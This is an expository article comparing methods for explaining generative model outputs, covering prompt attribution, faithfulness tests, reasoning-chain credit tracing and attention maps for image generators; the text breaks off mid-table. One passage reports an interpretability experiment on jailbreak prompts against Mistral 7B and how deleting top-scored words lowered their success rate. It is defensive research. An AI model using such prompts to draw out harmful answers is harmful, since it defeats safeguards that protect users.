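# Explaining the outputs of generative models: data attribution, circuit analysis and concept-based methods compared

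## What it means to explain a generated text or image

Explaining the output of a generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, means accounting for why it produced one particular text or image rather than another. This is part of explainable AI, a field whose best-known methods were developed when most models sorted things into categories or predicted a number. Generative models produce much larger outputs, such as a page of prose or a million pixels. In *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) judged the older methods often ill-suited to such models, at least partly because the outputs are so complex.

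People want different things from an explanation. An illustrator may want to know whether her published work influenced a generated picture. A company may want to know which line of its instructions led to a rude reply, and an engineer may want to know what happened inside the model when it invented a court case. Research has split in a similar way. Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on the output, input attribution does the same for parts of the prompt, and work on internal components looks for the computation inside the model that produced the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that these lines of work differ less than their separate vocabularies suggest, because they share three techniques: changing something and measuring the result, calculating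 gradients (the rate at which an output changes as another number changes), and fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one. Concept-based methods add explanations in terms of properties that people can name, such as "red" or "legal language".

### How a language model produces a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Models*, describe the basic operation: the model uses probability distributions to predict what might come next in a given context. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product of next-token probabilities:

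$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the second has a probability of 0.4 given the first, the pair has a probability of 0.2. The product for a full page is tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A long reply is hard to explain because every token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the prompt affects the sixth sentence both directly and through the five sentences before it. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can also produce a different text on the next run.

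Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The intermediate numbers that the network computes are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights, which are set during training, stay the same from one prompt to the next. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. Many image generators also use attention and similar layers.

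### How a diffusion model produces an image

Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, learn to undo damage. During training, engineers take a real image $x_0$ and add random noise to it in $T$ small steps. In the standard formulation, which *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) sets out, each step draws the next image from a normal distribution:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

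Here $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise enters at step $t$. By the end no trace of the original image remains. The network then has to learn the way back. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), an influential early version, it receives a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. Generation starts from pure noise and repeats one operation, the denoising step:

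$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Each denoising step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. Here $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. The basic design has as many denoising steps as noising steps, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. That could mean running the network hundreds or thousands of times for one picture. Faster samplers typically need 25 to 50 runs, according to Manduchi and colleagues.

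The prompt enters at every step. A separate text encoder turns it into vectors, and the denoising network takes these in alongside the noisy image, usually through attention. Engineers can strengthen the effect with guidance, the set of techniques for controllable generation that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) covers. One common form runs the network twice, with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

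$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

A weight $w$ above 1 pushes the picture further towards the prompt.

The prompt leaves much of an image unspecified, and the seed determines much of the rest. The seed is a number that fixes the random noise, both at the start and in any later steps where the sampler adds more. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of seeds, reported that certain seeds consistently gave greyscale images, prominent skies or borders around the picture, and that seeds also affected the position and size of objects. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that some seeds gave markedly more accurate compositions than others, in both the number of objects and their arrangement. So if someone asks for four apples and gets three, the seed may be part of the cause, and an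 explanation that only scores the words of the prompt will miss it. With the model and all settings unchanged, the same seed should give the same picture again, so an investigator can edit a single word and see what changes, though the result may not hold for other seeds.

### How researchers explain a classifier

A classifier's output is much easier to explain than a generated text or image. A classifier takes one input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for a class, such as 0.9 for "fireboat". An explanation gives each pixel a number for its contribution to that score. These numbers form a saliency map when displayed as a heat map over the photograph.

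The obvious number to use is the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, but it can fail badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a tiny example: a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and yet $x$ is plainly the reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

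$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the input parts add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

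Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to models in a method called SHAP. Start with no input parts present, add them one at a time, and record how much the score moves when part $i$ joins. Since the answer depends on which parts are already there, average it over every possible order. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the score with only the parts in $S$ present, then

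$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Twenty input parts have more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers estimate from a sample of them. They also have to decide how to represent an absent part, because most models cannot run with part of the input missing.

The two methods can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline values of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally because, when the inputs are changed from baseline to actual values one at a time, the output rises only after the second change, in either order.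 The inventors of integrated gradients called a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Mathematicians have since shown that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, and an attribution score always depends on choices like these.

A saliency map can also look right regardless of what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. Plain gradients changed, and so did GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation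 and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomization, but the plus and minus signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the originals. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images much like some of the maps.

Later work limited what one can conclude from the 2018 check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task and the data, and that plain and guided backpropagation both pass on tasks built for the purpose. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well on the check because patches of noise do not resemble each other. They also found that guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients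 in a different test, which covers regions of the image and compares the map with the change in the classifier's score. The 2018 check is good for catching maps that do not depend on the model, but poor for ranking methods.

Counterfactual explanations look for a small change to the input that would have altered a decision. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that a request for $16,000 less would have succeeded. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes the difficulties of applying this method to generative models. A generated text is not a single decision. The order and grammar of a prompt matter, so it can't be treated as a set of separate words. Deleting a phrase, masking it and replacing it with a synonym are different experiments and may give different answers. The most serious difficulty is that running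 the same prompt again may change the output, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. The paper avoids the first difficulty by passing the text to a classifier, for toxicity or political leaning for instance, and explaining the classifier's output. Attribution methods for generative models also need a single number to represent the text or image, called the attribution target.

### What one can ask about an output

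Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a withheld deposit, and the letter is stiff and legalistic and cites a statute.

The most natural question about an output is which words of the prompt led to it. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) defines explainability for generative AI in these terms, as understanding how the inputs influence the output. One can test an answer by editing the prompt, for example by deleting "withheld" or turning the landlord into a friend, and generating enough new outputs to distinguish the effect of the edit from random variation. A variant that takes less compute keeps the original letter and measures how much less probable it becomes under the edited prompt. With an image generator, one edits the prompt while keeping the seed fixed, then repeats the comparison with other seeds.

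The definition in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* does not cover where the legal phrasing came from. Explaining that requires naming training documents, and testing the explanation requires changing the training set while keeping the prompt fixed. Counterfactual retraining removes the named documents, trains the model again and compares the new output with the original. This tests whether the documents affected the letter, which resemblance alone does not show. Zhang and colleagues note that doing this for one example at a time requires a training run per example and overlooks interactions between examples. If the training set holds ten copies of the statute, removing one may have no effect even though removing all ten may change the output a great deal. For large models, researchers mostly use estimates such as influence functions, which predict the effect of retraining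 from gradients.

An explanation can also refer to concepts. For example, the letter may have come out stiff because the model represented the request as a legal matter. To test this, researchers look in the model's activations for a direction that represents legal language, or for a matching unit in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, and then weaken or strengthen it while the model runs. If the concept made the letter stiff, the letter should become chattier when they weaken the concept and stiffer when they strengthen it. Detecting the concept in the activations is not enough, because a network may carry information that has no effect on its output.

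Explaining how the model arrived at the number of the statute requires a more detailed account that names the parts of the network involved. For example, certain attention components may have carried information about "deposit" forward to the place where the citation begins, and certain MLP layers may have supplied the digits. Researchers can test this by switching those components off, or by overwriting their activations with ones from a run on another prompt, such as a letter about noisy neighbours, and checking whether the citation changes as predicted. An attribution graph, which maps such links for a single input, remains a hypothesis until interventions like these support it.

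All of these answers could be true of the same letter, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. For example, deleting "deposit" from the prompt may remove the citation without showing which documents the model learned the statute from.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the output, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but misdescribes how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

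Asking people whether an explanation seems good measures its plausibility, because people who need the explanation cannot see for themselves how the model worked. Checking whether users do better at their task does not show whether the explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

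A more direct test of a heat map is to erase the parts of the input with the highest scores and check that the output changes, then erase the parts with the lowest scores and check that it does not. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noticed a weakness of this approach with images. A picture with scrambled pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output score may drop for that reason alone. Prompts with parts removed and overwritten activations may have the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it futile to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it will always go wrong on some input, and it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

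Asking a model to explain its output does not reliably reveal what caused it, because the reply is another generated text and may only repeat the reasons people usually give for such an output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that training systems on human-written explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. A model's explanation may still suggest what to test. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared the plausibility of such explanations, as judged by another language model, with a measure of faithfulness based on swapping activations between runs. The two rose together on both datasets compared, more strongly on one than on the other, but the paper urges caution because the sample was small.

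## Tracing generated text back to the prompt

Integrated gradients and SHAP can score the parts of a prompt much as they score the pixels of a photograph, once someone has chosen an attribution target. A text such as the letter to the landlord has several possible targets, which measure different things.

### Choosing the attribution target

The simplest output to explain is a single token. At each step, a language model acts as a classifier with a very large number of classes, so any method for explaining classifiers can explain why "deposit" came next. This works well for a yes-or-no answer or a date. For a 300-token letter, it produces 300 separate attribution maps and no rule for combining them.

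The alternative is to score the whole text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, set out several ways of doing so in a framework called MExGen. If the model's probabilities are available, the investigator feeds it an edited prompt $x$ followed by the original reply $y^o$, reads off the probability of each of the reply's $\ell$ tokens, and averages the logarithms:

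$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y^o_t \mid x, y^o_1, \dots, y^o_{t-1})$$

After part of the prompt is deleted, the model rescores the original reply instead of writing a new one. Suppose a two-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 under the original prompt, and 0.5 and 0.1 after a word is deleted. The average log probability falls from −0.80 to −1.50, so the deleted word gets a score of about 0.7. Summing the log probabilities would rank the parts of the prompt in the same order, but averaging them allows comparison between replies of different lengths. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that reason about images as well as text, exponentiates this average to get a typical probability per token, which in this example is 0.45 before the deletion and 0.22 after it.

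Testing a long prompt word by word takes many model queries, so MExGen starts with sentences. It masks or replaces a few at a time, queries the model, and fits a linear model whose coefficients become the scores. It then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process. A second version uses Shapley values but only tries combinations of neighbouring parts. In both versions, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of parts. In one news summary, the method traced the word "motorway" to "M54", the name of a road in the article, which a search for copied words would have missed.

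For commercial models that return only text, MExGen obtains a new reply to each edited prompt and measures its similarity to the original reply, for example by comparing embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). In tests on summarization and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity scores produced much the same explanations as log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. Users saw differences in faithfulness between versions that the automatic tests had rated alike, though such impressions are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

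Log-probability counts a paraphrase as a different output. If a changed prompt leads the model to ask for the money back in other words, the original wording may become much less probable even though the new reply serves the same purpose. To address this, *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, which scores the prompt's content words, such as nouns and verbs, by their effect on the reply's meaning. The paper calls these words concepts, though they are parts of the prompt and unrelated to the model's internal activations. ConceptX keeps a random selection of the content words, changes the others, generates a reply, and compares the reply's embedding with that of a target text. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. ConceptX can delete the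 changed words or replace them with antonyms or with neutral substitutes written by another language model. The target can be the original reply, a reference text, or a single property such as "harmful".

Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 240 instructions that end with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and tend to draw stereotyped answers. On all three models, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases. TokenSHAP, a Shapley method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. The comparison slightly favors ConceptX because it leaves out function words, so the gender word competes with fewer words for the top places. But in a test on film-review sentences with Google's Gemma model, deleting TokenSHAP's top-scoring word shifted the sentiment more than deleting ConceptX's. The researchers attribute this to words such as "not" and "without",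 which ConceptX leaves out. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the most important word worked better than either method. However, a separate classifier judged the edited sentences, so this experiment shows which words affect that classifier's judgment and provides little evidence about Gemma.

Another of their experiments did test the model being explained. They took prompts designed to get harmful answers out of Mistral 7B, deleted the highest-scoring word from each, and had the model answer again. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time with no deletion, 38% after deleting a random word, 31% after deleting the word TokenSHAP scored highest, and 24% after deleting the word ConceptX scored highest.

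After choosing which text to explain, researchers must still choose which of the model's scores for that text to attribute to the prompt. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model's short answers to 120 questions. The study explained the same tokens using the logit (the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities), the probability, and the logarithm of the probability. The resulting rankings of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rankings can differ because a prompt word might, for example, raise the logits of "noir" and every other French word by the same amount and leave all other logits unchanged. That word would have a large effect on the logit of "noir" but no effect on its probability relative to other French words.

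### Credit that goes to earlier generated words

Nguyen's main example is a translation. Given the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, the model replies "Le chien est noir." The task is to explain why it wrote "noir".

When the model predicts "noir", its input consists of the prompt and the words it has already generated, "Le chien est". Integrated gradients scores all of these and gives most of the credit to the three French words. This is reasonable, since a French adjective is likely to follow "Le chien est". If the three words stay in the input but cannot receive credit, the same method gives most of the credit to "black". A third option is to explain the log-probability of the whole French sentence and score only the prompt, which also accounts for the effect of "dog" on "chien".

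All three maps are correct, but each applies to a different question. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the first map that the prompt hardly mattered. To prevent it, Nguyen asks researchers to state five things with any set of scores: the number being explained, the output it belongs to, what they held fixed, how the model generates, and which parts could receive credit.

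Excluding the generated words takes only a small change. With integrated gradients, using each generated token's actual embedding as its baseline makes its score zero. Before this change, the question-answering experiment gave 29% of the credit to the model's own words, 25% to the question, 10% to the standing instructions and 36% to formatting markers, especially the one that opens the text, which attracts attention without carrying any content. After the change, only a little over half of the five top-scoring prompt tokens were still in the top five. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and a longer reply contains many more generated words that can receive credit.

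Maps for the individual words of a long reply are hard to combine because the scores for different output words are on different scales. Integrated gradients has the completeness property, so the total of each map is the change in that word's score, which might be 1 for "est" and 8 for "noir". Adding the two maps then gives a result that is mostly about "noir". Rescaling every map to a total of 1 gives both words equal weight, but hides the fact that one of them depended far more on the input.

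Even the sum of the scores can be wrong. Nguyen's test model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the choice of subnetworks can switch abruptly, and gradients do not capture the jump. With 200 steps along the path, the sum missed the true change by a median of 47%. Freezing the choice of subnetworks reduced the median error to 17%. The rankings were still useful, because removing tokens in order of their scores did more damage than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested.

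Excluding generated words from attribution causes a problem when a model works through a calculation. The final answer may depend on the prompt mostly through the intermediate steps, and a map of direct effects omits this indirect influence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use a method called CAGE to trace credit back through the generated text. (Their graphs connect pieces of text, while the term attribution graph more often refers to a graph of features inside the model.) For each generated sentence, CAGE first uses an ordinary attribution method to score all the preceding text, including earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then redistributes each earlier generated sentence's share among that sentence's own sources, repeating this until all the credit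 has reached the prompt.

As an example, take a prompt with two sentences, P1 and P2, and a reply with a working step followed by an answer. The step draws 0.8 of its credit from P1 and 0.2 from P2. The answer draws 0.1 from P1, 0.3 from P2 and 0.6 from the step. Looking only at direct effects, P2 seems three times as important to the answer as P1. With the chain included, P1 gets $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$ and P2 gets $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$, which reverses the order. If $A$ is the matrix of direct shares, with the prompt's own rows set to zero, one formula does this for every sentence at once:

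$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Each power of $A$ adds the routes that are one link longer.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual sum of direct effects, using five attribution methods on four small Llama and Qwen models. They mixed irrelevant sentences into school maths problems and measured how many of the original sentences received close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. This measure assumes that the model used all the original sentences, and about equally. A second test, which doesn't assume this, removes the highest-scoring sentences first and checks how fast the original reply becomes improbable. CAGE did better in all 80 reported comparisons on this test, but the average gains were smaller, at 16% for the maths problems and 11% for the other two datasets.

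CAGE discards negative scores, so it cannot show that a sentence made the answer less likely. It also assumes that influence passes down a chain in fixed proportions, which need not be true of a transformer. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified way of tracing influence and do not claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

### Outputs that change from run to run

Re-scoring an existing reply avoids the randomness of sampling, but finding out what the model would have written instead requires generating new text many times. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative in tone, though some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average tone became positive, but the model still wrote many gloomy stories.

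Their counterfactual method works on such batches of replies. The user picks a classifier to judge the replies, a way of summarizing its results (such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic replies) and a threshold. If the result for the original prompt exceeds the threshold, the algorithm replaces each word in turn with underscores and generates a new batch of replies each time. Any word whose masking brings the result below the threshold is an explanation. The algorithm then masks combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest combinations, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. The user can also mask whole sentences.

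In one case study, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged the stories' political leaning. For a headline about a challenge to Donald Trump to debate, OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. With "Trump" masked it wrote none, and with "to" masked it wrote one. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance for smaller drops. If the true rate for a prompt were 60% and masking a word changed nothing, fewer than five of the ten stories would be right-leaning about one time in six, and the search tries every word, which makes such a result more likely to turn up. A drop from eight to one is harder to attribute to chance. Masking "to" may well have changed the stories, but simply because a headline with a gap in it is a different kind of prompt.

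A follow-up with new headlines gives better evidence because it did not involve underscores. Goethals and colleagues collected the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their use in prompts. New headlines rich in these words led to right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. The researchers did not try replacing other words in the same headlines, so rewording in general could explain some of the drop. A similar study of negative sentiment did include that comparison. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negativity of the output from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences of the prompt achieved most of that drop, lowering it to 0.31.

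### Testing explanations by removing or keeping words

Researchers commonly apply the erasure test for heat maps to text in two ways. Removing the highest-scoring words tests what *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls comprehensiveness. Keeping only those words and measuring how much of the output remains tests sufficiency. Researchers often repeat the test for larger and larger portions of the prompt and plot a curve. Nguyen points out that if the scores explain a whole reply in terms of the prompt, the tester should edit only the prompt and re-score the original reply, because generating a new reply answers a different question.

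Small plotting choices also affect what the curve shows. *Tracing the Evidence* plots the lowest value reached so far as it deletes more of the prompt, so the curve would not show whether a further deletion made the original reply more probable again.

A bigger worry is the one that scrambled pixels raise for images: a prompt reduced to "landlord deposit letter" is unlike ordinary text. One response is to require more of the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a set of interventions and the model has been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Few people who want an explanation are in a position to retrain the model, so most work tries to make the edits less disruptive. The neutral substitutes in ConceptX are an example. "Soft" tests take another approach and remove words at random, in line with the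 scores. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in the input with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise the test sets its embedding to zero. If $\Delta_0$ is the change in the model's next-token probabilities when every word is gone, and $\Delta$ is the change after this random thinning, then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

A value near 1 means that the kept words were enough to preserve the prediction. Soft comprehensiveness uses the same probabilities to remove words and divides the resulting change by $\Delta_0$.

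Some very large gains on such tests come from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. HETA explains one output token at a time and tries to catch effects that gradients miss. The function $x^2$ has a slope of zero at $x=0$, yet moving to $x=1$ changes its value by 1. The second derivative, which measures curvature, does register this. HETA gives input token $i$ the score

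$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the curvature of the target's log-probability around that token, $I_i$ is the shift in the model's next-token probabilities when the token is masked, and $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flowing towards the position of the target. The researchers set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5. Their own illustration of the benefit of curvature is a smooth function on a nearly flat stretch, which is an odd choice, because the second derivative is close to zero there too. In that situation the masking term would have to do the work.

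Computing all the second derivatives is infeasible for a long prompt, so HETA estimates them from random samples, and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model it used only the last six layers. It still takes more time and memory than simpler methods. On one dataset with the GPT-J model, HETA scored 10.3 for soft comprehensiveness, while nine other methods scored 2.1 or less. Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 passages that combine a piece of an unrelated story with the science text needed to answer a question, and HETA was the best at giving credit to the science text. Their measure for this cannot exceed 1, yet they report values of up to 5.1, so it is safer to rely on the order of the methods than on the size of the gaps between them.

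The soft tests have a more general problem. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method that assigns higher scores to words overall keeps more of them, which makes it easier to preserve a prediction. On film reviews, the average number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. The random scores achieved a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than all six established methods in the comparison, which got between 0.032 and 0.089.

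Their repair is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed proportion $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Squaring scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.34 without changing their order. All methods then keep the same number of words on average, and one can compare them at every value of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

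With this control in place, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency, but the other methods were close together and none was clearly best across two models and five datasets. For comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own new gradient-based method had the best average, but on one of the two models, random scores still did better on average than three of the established methods. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Similarly, ConceptX's lead over TokenSHAP became clear only once more than half of the prompt was restored. Huang and Chan did not retest HETA, whose faithfulness results come from the uncontrolled version of the test, so its lead remains unconfirmed. They acknowledge that the controlled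 test is still limited because a prompt with zeros in place of some of its words is unlike ordinary text.

### Content that was not in the prompt

Nguyen describes someone trying to find out why a summary contains a claim that is not in the source document. A map that includes the generated words attributes the claim mostly to those words, so the person could easily conclude that the document played no part. A map restricted to the document may reveal a sentence that triggered the error, which someone could then reword, but neither map shows where the false claim came from.

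The scores can look complete even though they leave out what the model learned in training. In CAGE, the prompt's shares in any generated sentence always add up to 1, so the prompt would get all the credit even for a date that came from the training data. Integrated gradients divides up the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on a baseline. Training affects both outputs, so it gets no score of its own.

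In the translation, too, the word "black" explains why the model wrote "noir" and not "blanc", but "noir" does not occur in the prompt. The model learned it from French text in its training data, and editing the prompt cannot show which text.

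## Tracing generated images back to the prompt

A heat map over a photograph of a fireboat shows which pixels raised a classifier's score for "fireboat". An image generator takes words as input and produces pixels, so a heat map over a generated picture instead marks the regions associated with one word of the prompt. A picture made from the prompt "monkey with hat walking" has separate maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking".

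The methods for classifiers are hard to apply here. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, rejected gradients because they would need a separate backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step. They also rejected editing the prompt, because even minor edits produced very different pictures in pilot experiments. Instead, they used the attention weights, which the network computes anyway.

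### How attention weights become a map

Tang and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator that denoises a compressed version of the picture. For an image 512 pixels wide, the compressed version is typically a 64 by 64 grid, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Many layers of the denoising network use cross-attention, which passes information from the prompt to positions in the image.

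Each position in the grid has a vector, and the network multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a query. Another matrix turns the vector for each prompt token into a key. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match, and the softmax function turns a position's scores for all the tokens into weights that add up to 1. If $Q$ holds the queries, $K$ the keys and $d$ is their length, the weights are

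$$F = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

If the scores at one position, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 2 for "monkey", 1 for "hat" and 0 for "walking", the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token also has a third vector, called its value. The network multiplies each value by its token's weight and adds the results to the information at that position.

The weights for "monkey" at all positions form a small map, but there are a great many of these. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with different matrices, and the network recomputes everything at every denoising step. DAAM, the method that Tang and colleagues introduced, enlarges all the maps for word $k$ to the size of the image and adds them up over steps $t$, layers $i$ and heads $h$:

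$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \tilde F^{(i)}_{t,h,k}[x,y]$$

Dividing the sum by the number of maps gives an average with the same pattern. DAAM gets an outline by keeping the pixels that reach a set fraction of the map's highest value, such as 0.4.

To test the outlines, the researchers generated 200 pictures, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped around. They traced the named objects by hand and computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the outline and the object divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. DAAM averaged between 0.58 and 0.65 at a threshold of 0.4. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 0.2, while CLIPSeg, a model built to outline objects, scored between 0.71 and 0.79. Because words such as "running" have no clear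 outline, people also rated the maps, giving about "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs. These ratings measure plausibility, as Tang and colleagues also said.

The maps can help diagnose failed pictures. When asked for "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often drew only one of the animals. In 1,000 prompts of this form, both objects appeared 52% of the time when they were of the same kind, and 61% otherwise. The maps of the two words also overlapped about twice as much for objects of the same kind. More than 70% of the pictures were correct when the overlap was low, compared with at most 36% when it was high. This correlation doesn't show whether the overlap causes the failure or results from it. If a picture has only one animal, the maps of both words may highlight that animal.

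### Maps for diffusion transformers

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the older design with a multimodal diffusion transformer, in which image patches and prompt tokens attend to each other in the same layers. Each layer updates the prompt vectors as well as the image vectors. Researchers can still read the attention weights between words and patches, but only for words in the prompt, and adding another word would change the image.

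*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) gets around this by adding words without changing the image. The user lists words such as "dragon" and "sky", and the network processes them with the same weights it uses for the prompt. These extra tokens receive information from the image patches and from each other, but pass none to the patches or the prompt. At each layer, the method takes the attention outputs, the vectors that attention produces by mixing the values. It computes the dot product between each patch's output and each word's output, applies a softmax across the words, and averages over layers.

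Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on two sets of photographs with outlined objects. The table gives the mean IoU.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation (one main object) | Pascal VOC (several classes) |
|---|---|---|
| DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL | 0.65 | 0.11 |
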